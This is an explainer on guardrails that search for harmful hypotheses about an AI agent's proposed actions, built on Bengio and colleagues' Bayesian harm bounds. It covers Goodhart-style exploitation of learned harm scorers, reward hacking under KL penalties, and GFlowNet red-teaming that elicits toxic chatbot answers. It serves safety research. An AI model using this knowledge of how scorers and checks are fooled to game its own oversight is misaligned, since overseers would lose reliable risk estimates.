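# How harm-seeking hypothesis generators fail: exploited harm scorers, implausible stories and unstable training

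## Why a guardrail would search for harmful hypotheses

A harm-seeking hypothesis generator is a machine-learning model that looks for explanations of the available evidence under which a proposed action would do serious harm. It is meant to be part of a guardrail, which estimates the risk of each action an AI system proposes and blocks those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Most existing guardrails simply label a prompt or an output safe or unsafe. The generator is meant for a more ambitious kind that accounts for uncertainty about the world. Several explanations usually fit the same observations, and an action that is harmless under most of them can be disastrous under one.

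In February 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio compared the search for harmful hypotheses to something people already do in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. When people think of a worst case that nothing they know rules out, they hesitate or look for a safer way to get what they want. The proposal is to have a guardrail do the same thing quantitatively.

### The committee and its gloomiest member

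Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain harm estimates using a committee. Each member has a theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. When someone proposes an action, every member estimates the probability that it would cause harm. Averaging these estimates can understate the risk when the correct member is in the minority. Acting on the highest estimate avoids this, because it is always at least as high as the correct member's.

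The drawback is that one theory predicting harm from every action can block them all. But theories are not equally good, so the paper uses probability theory to weight each one by its plausibility.

A hypothesis (the paper's word is "theory") is an explanation of the evidence that also predicts what an action would lead to. Its prior probability is how probable it was before the evidence arrived; a common choice gives simpler hypotheses more. Its likelihood is the probability it gave to the evidence that did arrive. Multiply the two, rescale so that the results for all hypotheses sum to one, and the outcome is the posterior probability. With h for a hypothesis and D for the data:

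P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × P(D | h)

The search then looks for the hypothesis that makes the following product as large as possible, where x stands for the situation and the proposed action:

P(h | D) × P(harm | x, h, D)

This product is the probability that the hypothesis is true multiplied by the probability of harm if it is true. In an invented example, an AI agent proposes to delete a folder that nobody has opened for a year from a company's server.

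| Hypothesis | Posterior probability (rounded) | Probability of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The folder holds stale copies | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0095 |
| The folder holds the only backup of a customer database | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| A saboteur has wired the deletion to a hospital's power supply | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 |

The backup hypothesis ranks first. The sabotage hypothesis predicts more harm but ranks lower because its posterior is tiny. Suppose the guardrail blocks actions at a risk of 0.1 or more. The average harm probability over all three hypotheses is about 0.05, so a guardrail that uses the average would allow the deletion. A guardrail that uses the backup hypothesis's harm probability, 0.9, would block it.

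Bengio's February essay compares the product itself with the threshold, which in this case (0.045 against 0.1) would permit the deletion unless someone set the threshold lower. The August paper uses the product only to pick the hypothesis, then compares that hypothesis's harm probability alone with the threshold. The paper's test is stricter at any given threshold, and it is the only one of the two supported by a theorem.

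### What the theorem guarantees

Proposition 3.3 of the 2024 paper establishes that, given enough independent data, the hypothesis with the largest product predicts at least as much harm as the true hypothesis does. If an action is safe enough under that hypothesis, it is therefore at least as safe in reality.

The search picks the hypothesis w with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, so w's product is at least that of the true hypothesis t. With enough data, t has the highest posterior, so P(t | D) is at least P(w | D). The first inequality therefore still holds if we replace P(w | D) with P(t | D). Dividing both sides by P(t | D) then shows that w's harm probability is at least t's.

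The guardrail's risk estimate is reliable only if the true hypothesis ranks first. If the backup hypothesis is removed from the table and the sabotage story is true, the stale-copies hypothesis ranks first, and the guardrail estimates the risk at 0.01 when it is actually 1. This does not contradict the proposition, which guarantees that some number of observations is enough to put the true hypothesis first but does not specify how many. In this example, there have not yet been enough.

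The bound also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. This assumption fails for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues call it unrealistic, and they prove another bound over a set of credible hypotheses that doesn't require it.

The true hypothesis must also be on the list, with a prior above zero. The paper's appendix gives an example of what can happen otherwise. If a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and the only hypotheses allowed are that it is biased towards heads or equally biased towards tails, belief swings back and forth between the two wrong answers forever.

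The list must be countable, and no two hypotheses on it may predict exactly the same distribution of observations. The second condition is easy to overlook, but it matters a good deal for safety because two hypotheses can agree about everything observed so far and disagree only about an action nobody has tried. More of the same data can't separate them, so their relative probability stays where the priors set it. Even when predictions do differ, the more similar they are, the less the true hypothesis gains on its rival with each observation. A rival that differs only about rare events, such as catastrophes, is therefore ruled out very slowly.

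Finally, the proposition concerns exact posteriors and an exact maximum. A guardrail built from neural networks has neither.

### Why a model has to do the searching

With three hypotheses, anyone can fill in the table and find the winner, but the real list is infinite. Bengio proposes representing hypotheses as computer programs of any length, with a prior that halves for every extra bit of description. There are about 10^30 different strings of 100 bits, and 100 bits is a very short program. Evidence eliminates most candidates but may still leave far too many to check.

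Evaluating even one candidate hypothesis can take a lot of computation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of wet grass. It is easy to estimate the probability of wet grass given rain, but estimating the probability of rain given wet grass requires considering snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other way that grass gets wet, in all their combinations. A guardrail would have to do this kind of calculation for every action it checks, while the agent waits.

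The proposed way out is amortised inference: train a neural network once, at great cost, so that it can produce good candidates quickly afterwards. Specifically, Bengio suggests a network that samples hypotheses from P(h | harm, x, D), the distribution that would be right if one learned that the action had ended in harm. This sounds like a different target from the product above, but by Bayes' rule it is the same quantity, rescaled to sum to one. Sampling hypotheses "given harm" therefore means sampling them in proportion to posterior times probability of harm. (Better still, he writes, would be a mathematical proof that no dangerous hypothesis exists, an approach his collaborator David Dalrymple proposes to explore. Without one, the guardrail has to treat a failed search as evidence of safety, and that evidence is only as good as the search.)

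A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a generator trained for this kind of sampling. It builds an object piece by piece, such as a text word by word, and receives a reward when the object is complete. It learns to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever earns the highest reward. With the products in the table as rewards, a pure maximiser would propose the lost backup every time. A perfectly trained GFlowNet would propose it in about 83% of draws, the stale copies in about 17%, and the saboteur in roughly one draw in 55,000. Sampling in proportion to reward is useful for a guardrail because an action can be dangerous for several unrelated reasons, and a generator that keeps returning to one of them will miss the rest.

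For a text written from left to right, the generator's probability for the text, multiplied by the total reward of all possible texts, should equal that text's reward, and training penalises any departure. The total cannot be computed because there are endlessly many possible texts, so many implementations learn an estimate of it alongside the generator. *GFlowRL* (2026), a paper on training large language models this way, identifies that learned estimate as a key source of instability.

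### The parts, and how they break

A complete system has four parts. The generator reads the evidence and the proposed action and writes a hypothesis, such as "the folder holds the only backup". The harm scorer, a learned model, estimates from 0 to 1 how probable harm is if that hypothesis is true. A plausibility estimate supplies the other factor, the hypothesis's posterior probability. This estimate may come from an estimator, a model that assigns probabilities to statements but doesn't propose any, or from a cruder substitute. The guardrail decides whether to block the action based on the worst credible hypothesis the search has found. During training, the harm score and the plausibility estimate together make up the generator's reward.

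The published designs separate proposing from judging. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of Scientist AI, Bengio's wider research programme. In this version, an "Explainer" suggests statements and a "Predictor" assigns their probabilities. This separation does not guarantee that the judge is reliable. The 2024 paper already allows for a language model that supplies the definition of harm "perhaps unreliably".

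Such a system can fail in three ways. First, the generator can exploit the scorer with a hypothesis that gets a high harm score even though the action would hurt nobody if it were true. For example, the hypothesis that the folder once belonged to a poisoner sounds sinister, but deleting the folder would still be harmless. Second, the generator can produce contrived hypotheses like the hospital saboteur, which would mean real harm if true but have a negligible posterior. These get through when a well-told story inflates the plausibility estimate. Third, if the scorer keeps learning from the generator's output, each update to one model changes the other's task, and training may never stabilize.

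In February 2024, Bengio worried less about false hypotheses than about missing ones. A false hypothesis makes the guardrail too cautious, whereas a missing one leaves it confidently wrong, and sampling from the network won't reveal the gap because the network almost never produces what it has missed. This ranking seems right when the generator's mistakes are accidental, but rewarding the generator for harmful hypotheses can make its mistakes systematic. Wherever the scorer overrates harm or the estimator overrates plausibility, the reward is too high, and training moves the generator towards the overrated hypotheses. False hypotheses then become more than occasional noise and can crowd out the real hazards the search was supposed to find, causing the guardrail to miss them.

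Bengio and colleagues end the 2024 paper with six open problems. One is how to search efficiently for a cautious theory, and they tentatively suggest sampling at a low "temperature", which concentrates the samples on the highest rewards. Another is overcaution, because some simple theories may fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. A mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help to limit this problem. A third is how to correct for errors in a learned risk estimator, and in particular how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not found loopholes in it.

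That last worry concerns the agent, but a harm-seeking hypothesis generator could also exploit the learned estimator's errors. The agent gains when the estimator underrates the risk of an action, while the generator gains when the estimator overrates the harm of a hypothesis. A guardrail hardened against one kind of exploitation could therefore remain vulnerable to the other.

The remaining problems are how to estimate posteriors, how to turn an ordinary-language definition of harm into something with a probability, and how to work with partial explanations. The last problem directly affects the generator. A cautious story such as "The folder holds the only backup" describes one thing that might be true, so it is only part of a theory. Proposition 3.3 covers complete theories, which assign a probability to all the data, so a bound for stories still has to be derived.

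### Direct evidence and related systems

There appears to be no published test of a generator trained on a harm reward to propose hypotheses about the world, so the evidence on these failures is almost all indirect. It consists of the theory above and a small simulated gambling problem in the 2024 paper. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio's summary of that paper, describes the simulated settings as toys in which the Bayesian calculations are exact, so the simulation has no learned generator that could go wrong. GFlowNets have learned to sample causal theories from approximate posteriors, but Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that the theories so far were short and specific to one domain.

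The rest comes from related systems: automated red teaming, in which one model searches for prompts that make another misbehave; auditing agents, which look for hidden flaws in a model; generators of dangerous driving scenarios; and reward models, which are learned scorers used to train chatbots.

The closest system to a harm-seeking hypothesis generator is a guardrail called ARBITER. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to write the strongest plausible harmless reading of a user's prompt and, independently, the strongest plausible harmful one, then weigh the two and give a verdict. It outperformed existing guardrails on three benchmarks, which is some evidence that spelling out a harmful reading helps. But its hypotheses are about what a prompt means, and it learned by imitating worked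 examples written by its own base model. Its training didn't reward it for finding harm, so its success is little evidence about whether a generator would exploit a scorer.

Red teaming comes closer in that respect, because its generator is rewarded for harm. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) report in *Stable-GFlowNet* that GFlowNets trained for red teaming are prone to instability, loss of variety and gibberish, and that unreliable rewards make the loss of variety worse. Red teaming still has an advantage, because the scorer can judge the target model's actual response to the generated prompt. A guardrail has to decide before anyone carries out the action, so its scorer can judge only the generator's hypothesis about the world.

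## How the reward decides which hypotheses are found

The search described so far targets posterior probability times probability of harm. A developer training a generator could use a simpler reward instead, either rewarding harm alone or rewarding harm and penalizing implausibility. The choice of reward largely determines which hypotheses reach the guardrail.

### A software update for the water pumps

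Suppose an AI agent proposes to install a software update on the pumps that supply a town's water. The possible hypotheses are as follows.

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | True probability of harm | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as tested | 0.929 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Pump fault: the update stalls one type of pump that nobody tested | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sabotage plots: 1,000 variants of an elaborate conspiracy to poison the water through the update | 0.000001 each | 0.99 | 0.99 |
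| Alarming maintenance: the update starts a harmless flush of the pipes, described in frightening words | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.95 |

The search should find the pump fault. The sabotage plots are contrived, and the maintenance described in alarming terms exploits the scorer, which reacts to the wording. The next section explains why learned scorers do this. For simplicity, the posteriors here are exact.

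The next table shows what a perfectly trained generator would return under five rewards. A maximiser always returns the single hypothesis with the highest reward. The percentages are for a generator that samples in proportion to the reward, except in the KL row, where they describe the optimal distribution under the KL penalty.

| Reward | Best single hypothesis | Works as tested | Pump fault | All sabotage plots | Alarming maintenance |
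|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score alone | A sabotage plot | under 0.01% | 0.04% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Harm score with a KL penalty (λ = 0.05) | Alarming maintenance | under 0.01% | 0.008% | 18% | 82% |
| Posterior × score | Pump fault | 2.6% | 68% | 2.8% | 27% |
| Posterior to the power 0.2 × score | Alarming maintenance | under 0.01% | 0.4% | 99% | 0.6% |
| Score, if the posterior is at least 0.02 | Pump fault | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0 | 0 |

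### Harm score alone

If the harm score is the whole reward, the posterior does not affect which hypotheses are found. Each sabotage plot scores 0.99 and the pump fault scores 0.4, so a maximiser returns a plot. A sampler that draws hypotheses in proportion to their reward would return the pump fault only about once in 2,500 draws, because there are a thousand plots and one pump fault.

Even if engineers tried the update on the untested pumps and found no fault, the generator would keep returning sabotage plots. Someone could write such a plot about almost any action, so this reward leads the generator to a story that scores near 1 whether or not the update is safe.

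When Kwon and colleagues trained GFlowNets for red teaming with a toxicity classifier's score as the only reward, the generators produced no successful attacks. They had converged on gibberish that the classifier gave modest scores.

### What a KL penalty permits

The usual remedy in language-model training is a KL penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If q(h) is the probability that the generator proposes hypothesis h, and p(h) is its probability under a reference distribution, then

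KL(q‖p) = Σ q(h) × log(q(h) / p(h))

Training maximises the average harm score minus λ times this divergence, so a larger λ penalises moving away from the reference more heavily. The reference is normally a fixed language model, but here we assume the reference is the exact posterior, which is the most favourable case for the penalty.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a paper on reward hacking in language models, includes a short derivation of the best distribution under this objective. Raising q(h) slightly changes the objective at a rate of score(h) − λ log(q(h)/p(h)) − λ. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every hypothesis, since otherwise moving some probability from one to another would still improve the total. So log(q(h)/p(h)) equals score(h)/λ plus a constant, which means

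q(h) ∝ p(h) × exp(score(h)/λ)

The score causes trouble because it is in an exponent. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, explains that the relative odds of any two outputs after training are their odds under the reference multiplied by exp(score difference/λ). Harm scores differ by at most 1, so with λ at 0.05 the multiplier can be as large as e^20, or about 485 million. Any one sabotage plot is nearly a million times less probable than "works as tested" under the reference, but with the largest multiplier the trained generator would propose it about 400 times as often.

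If the generator draws only from a set of hypotheses with total posterior m, the penalty is λ × log(1/m). For the thousand sabotage plots together, m is 0.001 and the penalty is about 0.35, which lowers their score from 0.99 to 0.64. The alarming maintenance has a penalty of 0.23 and keeps 0.72. The pump fault has the smallest penalty, 0.14, but its score starts at only 0.4 and falls to 0.26. The penalty grows with the logarithm of implausibility, so something a thousand times less believable loses only 0.35 more.

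Raising λ helps only modestly. The pump fault's share of draws peaks at about 17%, when λ is near 0.24, and even there the generator returns the alarming maintenance more often than the fault. At λ = 1 it returns "works as tested" in 89% of draws, which leaves few for other hypotheses.

The penalty also takes no account of which outputs are right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses language models trained against automatic answer-checkers, notes that a KL penalty depends only on the trained model and the reference. A bound on the divergence guarantees that exploits stay rare only if they were rare under the reference to start with and the bound is tight. *Wrong the Same Way* proves something related: outputs with equal scores keep the odds they had under the reference, whatever λ is. If a real fault and a fake one both score 0.95, the penalty does nothing to separate them. (Nor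 does the product of posterior and score.)

The formula describes a spread of hypotheses, but in practice training often ends with just one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this collapse to maximising expected reward, which a KL term only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that at the optimum each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, as in a GFlowNet.

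### Scores without a ceiling

The harm score so far has had a maximum of 1. If the score is unbounded, a KL penalty can fail no matter how strong it is. A developer might reasonably prefer an unbounded measure of severity, such as the expected number of people hurt, because poisoning a town is far worse than leaving it without water for an hour.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured reward as an output's true value plus an error. The error can make the reward heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that a model can then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, even if its outputs are no better on average than the reference model's.

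The proof moves a small probability, c/t, onto outputs whose reward exceeds a high threshold t. This adds about c or more to the average reward. The divergence this adds is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which those outputs became more frequent. If the reward has a heavy tail, this divergence goes to zero as t grows.

For example, suppose that one in t² outputs from the reference has a reward above t. A model that exceeds a reward of one million once in every 100,000 draws raises its average reward by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.00015. If it instead exceeds a reward of one billion once in every 100 million draws, the gain is at least as large, but the divergence is only about 0.0000002. For any fixed λ, a high enough threshold therefore makes the divergence penalty negligible compared with the gain.

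Severity scores for written hypotheses are vulnerable to this problem. The death toll in a story has no upper limit, and adding another zero doesn't make the text much less probable under a language model. A generator could therefore get an enormous average score by very occasionally producing an outrageous story. If the score is a probability of harm, this gains almost nothing, because changing one draw in 100,000 can raise the average by at most 0.00001. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophic case.

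A ceiling on the reward removes the distinction between outcomes that exceed it. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses. Likewise, a guardrail that estimates only the probability of "serious harm" treats a burst water main and a mass poisoning alike if both meet the definition. One could recover some of the difference by defining several levels of harm and blocking the worst ones at a lower probability.

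Existing scorers may not have the heavy-tailed errors that the theorem warns about. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, scoring 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings also found no string that would raise the average reward much. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have raised it by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty makes the true value of the outputs grow without limit, but they say that independence seems false in practice. A ceiling on the score rules out only the heavy-tail failure, and the multiplier of 485 million came from a score that never exceeded 1.

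A different penalty can help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence, which charges more for large increases in an output's probability. In one standard version (order 2), the best distribution is

q(h) ∝ p(h) × max(score(h) − t, 0)

where the threshold t depends on how much divergence the developer allows. The score now multiplies the reference probability directly instead of appearing in an exponent. In their experiments, both with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with strings designed to fool the reward model, the stronger penalty kept the measured reward closer to the true one than KL did. The allowance still has to be right. If it is generous enough to push t up to 0.4, the pump fault gets no draws at all.

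### Posterior times score, and the cap it sets

At t = 0 this formula is posterior times score, the target that Bengio and colleagues propose. In the pump example, the pump fault has the largest product, 0.024, followed by 0.0095 for the alarming maintenance, 0.0009 for "works as tested" and about 0.000001 for each sabotage plot.

For a proportional sampler, the product also limits how often any group of implausible hypotheses can turn up. Take a set S with total posterior m. Its share of the draws is

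share(S) = Σ over S of p(h) × score(h), divided by the average score

where the average is over all hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors. No score exceeds 1, so the sum over S is at most m. Therefore

share(S) ≤ m / average score

In the example, the average score is about 0.035. The sabotage plots have a total posterior m of 0.001, so they can take at most 2.8% of the draws, however they are written. The number of variants doesn't matter as long as their posteriors still add up to 0.001. For the KL-penalised generator, the same argument gives a limit of m × e^(1/λ), which is 485,000 for the sabotage plots at λ = 0.05. A share can't exceed 1, so this limit doesn't restrict how many of the draws they can take.

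The cap is loosest when the action is safe, because the average score is low. Suppose engineers rule out the pump fault and someone corrects the scorer's mistake about the maintenance. Sabotage plots would then make up about half the draws, though nothing has made them more believable. A maximiser would still return "works as tested", since its product is about 900 times that of any single plot. So a guardrail that uses a sampler should check the product for each hypothesis it draws, rather than treat the appearance of a frightening story as a warning.

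Maximisers have a different weakness: their result depends on how finely the hypotheses are divided. If the generator splits the pump fault into three equally probable versions, say for three different water pressures, each has a product of 0.008, and the alarming maintenance has a higher product than any of them. A sampler doesn't have this problem because the three versions together get the same share as before.

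The product does little to offset scoring errors on fairly plausible hypotheses. The alarming maintenance hypothesis accounts for 27% of the draws, and it would rank first if the estimator gave it a posterior of 0.026 instead of 0.01.

### Plausibility to a power below 1

Any long text has a tiny probability, so if the reward simply multiplies plausibility by harm, the plausibility term can outweigh the harm score. A common fix is to raise plausibility to a power below 1, which shrinks the relative differences. At a power of 0.2, a posterior of 0.01 becomes 0.4 and one of one in a million becomes 0.06.

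This changes the outcome in the pump example. The alarming maintenance now gets 0.378 and the pump fault 0.228, so a maximiser returns the maintenance. Each sabotage plot gets only 0.062, but there are a thousand of them, so a proportional sampler returns one about 99% of the time.

The cap no longer applies because flattening the posterior, by raising it to a power a below 1, favors repetition. Splitting a hypothesis with posterior p into N equally probable variants changes its total weight from p^a to N × (p/N)^a, an increase by a factor of N^(1−a). With a = 0.2 and a thousand variants, the total weight grows 251-fold. At a = 1 it stays the same. A text generator can produce variants with almost no effort, since it can always change a name or add a detail.

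This also matters at powers above 0.2. In the example, a sampler draws sabotage plots more often than the pump fault at any power below about 0.71, and a maximiser ranks the alarming maintenance above the fault at any power below about 0.48.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, study a family of distributions that includes all these rewards except the hard cutoff:

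q(h) ∝ p(h)^a × exp(b × r(h))

With a = 1 and the harm score as r, this is the KL-penalised optimum. With a = 0, the reference has no influence. If r is the logarithm of the harm score and b = 1, then a = 1 gives posterior times score, and a smaller a gives the flattened product. They suggest using a small set of questions with known correct answers to choose the exponents, and found that this made the results more robust to a faulty reward. For a guardrail, that would require past actions whose real outcomes are known, including some disasters.

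### The flattened product in red teaming

The best-documented use of such a reward is in red teaming. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained a small language model, GPT-2, as a GFlowNet that writes prompts to make a chatbot give toxic answers. The reward for a prompt x was

R(x) = exp(average log toxicity / β) × p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

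Here "toxicity" is a classifier's probability that the chatbot's answer is toxic, with the logarithm averaged over five answers, and p_ref is the prompt's probability under a reference model. The constants β and γ are "temperatures", and lowering either one makes the reward depend more sharply on its term. The main experiments used β = 0.1 and γ = 1, which raises the toxicity score to the tenth power and leaves the reference probability unchanged.

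The paper illustrates the difficulty of balancing the two terms with three prompts, all grammatical and all highly toxic according to the classifier.

| Prompt | Length in words | Log toxicity term | Log reference term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17 | −0.06 | −83.09 |
| Second | 16 | −0.01 | −87.53 |
| Third | 10 | −0.04 | −25.96 |

The toxicity terms are almost identical, but the reference terms differ so much that a sampler following this reward would produce the third prompt more than 10^24 times as often as either of the others. Length probably explains part of the gap, since every extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. But length is a poor reason to ignore an attack, and would be an equally poor reason to ignore a hazard that takes two sentences to describe.

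Adjusting the temperatures replaces one failure with another. Lee and colleagues explain that if β is much smaller, the generator is likely to drift towards unnatural prompts that the classifier wrongly rates as toxic. If γ is small, it writes natural prompts that do no harm. When they tried values of β from 0.01 to 1, the GFlowNet lost much of either its variety or its success rate.

To solve this, they added a second stage of training. They kept the first-stage prompts with a toxicity score above 0.7 and a log probability above −100, then retrained the original model to imitate them all equally. In effect, this replaces the flattened product with two hard cutoffs, so all three prompts in the table would pass and count the same.

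Against the chatbot Gemma-2b-it, the share of prompts that drew a toxic answer rose from 11.57% to 85.16%. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which was not used in that training, the share for the same prompts rose from about 5% to 27%. In a separate run against Llama-2-7b-chat, the first stage took nearly 42 hours and the second about two. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reached 98% against Gemma-2b-it, but its prompts were nearly identical to one another and failed completely on nine of the ten other models tried.

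None of this fixed the scorer. When Lee and colleagues used an older hate-speech classifier as the scorer instead, the generator learned to write prompts that received high scores but drew no toxic answers.

These results are from 2024 and used small models, and red teaming has different aims from a guardrail. A red team wants as many working attacks as possible and cares about naturalness mostly because odd-looking prompts are easy to filter out. A guardrail needs the probability of each hazard. With Lee and colleagues' exponents applied to the water pump example, and the posterior used in place of the reference probability, the alarming maintenance would make up 87% of the draws and the pump fault about one in 1,100.

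### Hard cutoffs and the credible set

A hard cutoff removes hypotheses below a minimum plausibility and ranks the rest by harm score alone. In the pump example, a minimum posterior of 0.02 leaves "works as tested" and the pump fault, and the fault wins easily. A minimum of 0.005 lets in the alarming maintenance, which then wins, and a minimum of 0.1 excludes the fault. The reward provides no basis for choosing among these cutoffs. The result also depends on how hypotheses are divided. If the pump fault were split into ten versions at 0.006 each, all of them would fall below 0.02.

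In red teaming, cutoffs have worked well. With the same GFlowNet training method that Lee and colleagues used, Kwon and colleagues found 14 distinct successful attacks when they multiplied the score by the reference probability, and 65 when they used a minimum log probability instead. (A cutoff based on each prompt's least probable words did slightly better.)

Bengio and colleagues define a more principled cutoff for when observations aren't independent. They rank the hypotheses from most to least probable and include a hypothesis in the credible set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total of posteriors up to and including it. The guardrail then uses the highest harm probability in the set, without further weighting.

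In the water pump example, the pump fault makes up 0.06 of a running total of 0.989, or about 6%, so it is in the set when α is 0.05 but not when α is 0.1. The alarming maintenance enters the set when α falls to about 0.01, and the sabotage plots enter when it falls to about one in a million.

Proposition 4.5 of their paper gives a rule for choosing α. Let δ be the acceptable chance of failure. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail's estimate is never below the true probability of harm, however many observations arrive. The proof relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior. When this holds, the posterior is always larger than α. Since the running total can't exceed 1, the true hypothesis is in the set, so the highest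 harm probability in the set is at least the true probability of harm.

Suppose the true hypothesis had a prior of 0.02 and the developer accepts a 5% chance of failure. Then α must be below 0.001, and the set contains everything except the sabotage plots. The estimate is 0.4 with correct harm probabilities. The flawed scorer raises it to 0.95, which is overcautious but doesn't break the guarantee. To guard against a sabotage plot with a prior of one in a million, the developer would need α below 0.00000005. The set would then include all the plots, and the guardrail would block the update. Since nobody knows which hypothesis is true, the developer has to choose α by deciding how improbable a danger they are willing to ignore.

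Without independent data, the product of posterior and harm probability gives a much weaker guarantee. Proposition 4.3 bounds the probability of harm by the largest product divided by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. Here that is 0.024 divided by 0.001, or 24, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues consider the credible set much safer, though they also say it is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. This is probably because deciding whether a hypothesis belongs to the set requires the total probability of everything ranked above it, whereas a generator can learn to sample from a product without listing the alternatives.

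Both methods were tested in a simulated gambling game with ten levers. Each lever's average payout depended on a hidden pattern, and the 1,024 possible patterns were the hypotheses. A payout above a set limit made the machine explode and ended the game, which otherwise lasted up to 25 turns. A guardrail could forbid levers whose estimated risk was too high.

Over 10,000 games, the results for the credible-set guardrail depended strongly on α. With α near 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the risk over all hypotheses. The guardrail based on the product was about as conservative as the credible-set guardrail with a small α.

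A separate test, in which the agent pulled levers at random, exposed a problem with large values of α. The guardrail usually underestimated the risk for levers with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Overall, its estimate was at or above the true risk more often than the theorem requires, but most of those overestimates were for the less dangerous levers.

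## How a generator exploits a learned harm scorer

In the water-pump example, the harmless maintenance hypothesis ranked first under two of the five rewards because the harm scorer overrated it. Training pushes the generator toward such mistakes, since a text can score highly either because it describes real harm or because the scorer overrates it.

A generator exploiting a learned harm scorer is an example of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Later papers such as *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) use their terms.

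### Selection on noise

Developers train a harm scorer on hypotheses that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Even if the scorer's errors on new hypotheses of the same sort are small and average out to zero, a generator that searches for the highest scores tends to select hypotheses that the scorer overrates. Suppose every hypothesis in a batch has a true harm probability of 0.3, and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will typically be about 0.46 in a batch of 1,000 and about 0.54 in a batch of a million. Since all the hypotheses have the same true probability, the excess over 0.3 is entirely scorer error.

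Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart: the score is the true value plus noise, and anyone who selects on the score also selects on the noise. If both parts are normally distributed and independent, and the noise averages zero, then

expected true value = average + (score − average) × V(true) / (V(true) + V(noise))

where V stands for variance. With equal variances, a hypothesis that scores 0.4 above average is really only about 0.2 above it. A developer who knows the variances can correct for this, and the hypothesis with the highest score is still the best bet. *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest type to beat.

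*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the noise in a score has a heavier tail than the goal itself, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the strong regime and distinguishes it from a weak regime, where further optimisation is merely useless.

### Failure outside the training range

In ordinary incident reports, words such as "toxic" and "fatal" mostly accompany real harm, so a scorer can match nearly all its labels by relying on them. But once these words raise the generator's reward, training moves it towards texts packed with them, a kind of text that nobody has labelled. The scorer can overestimate the harm in all of these texts, so its errors need not average out to zero.

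This is extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves outside the range where the score tracked the goal. No formula can correct for it, because the labelled data provide no basis for estimating the correction. Held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so testing on them won't reveal the problem either, and a scorer can pass every test its developers run yet fail as soon as a generator starts training against it.

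The other two types are easier to recognise. In causal Goodhart, the measured feature correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, long incident reports tend to describe serious incidents, but making a hypothesis longer doesn't make the action it describes more dangerous. In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure on purpose. A generator can exploit a scorer without intending to, because selection for high scores is enough, but a capable language model that can work out what its scorer rewards might find exploits much faster.

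### Rare harms and common false flags

Even without any optimisation, a good scorer gives mostly false flags when real harms are rare. Suppose 0.1% of hypotheses are truly harmful, and the scorer catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 hypotheses, 100 are harmful and the scorer flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged hypotheses, or 8.7%, are harmful. In general, the share of flags that are right is

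b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of hypotheses that are truly harmful, r the share of those that the scorer catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags. For half the flags to be right, f would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%.

A generator rewarded for producing flagged hypotheses learns to produce more of them. If training makes all flagged hypotheses more frequent by the same factor, as it does with a KL penalty when their scores are equal, almost all of the generator's hypotheses end up flagged, and 91% of those are harmless.

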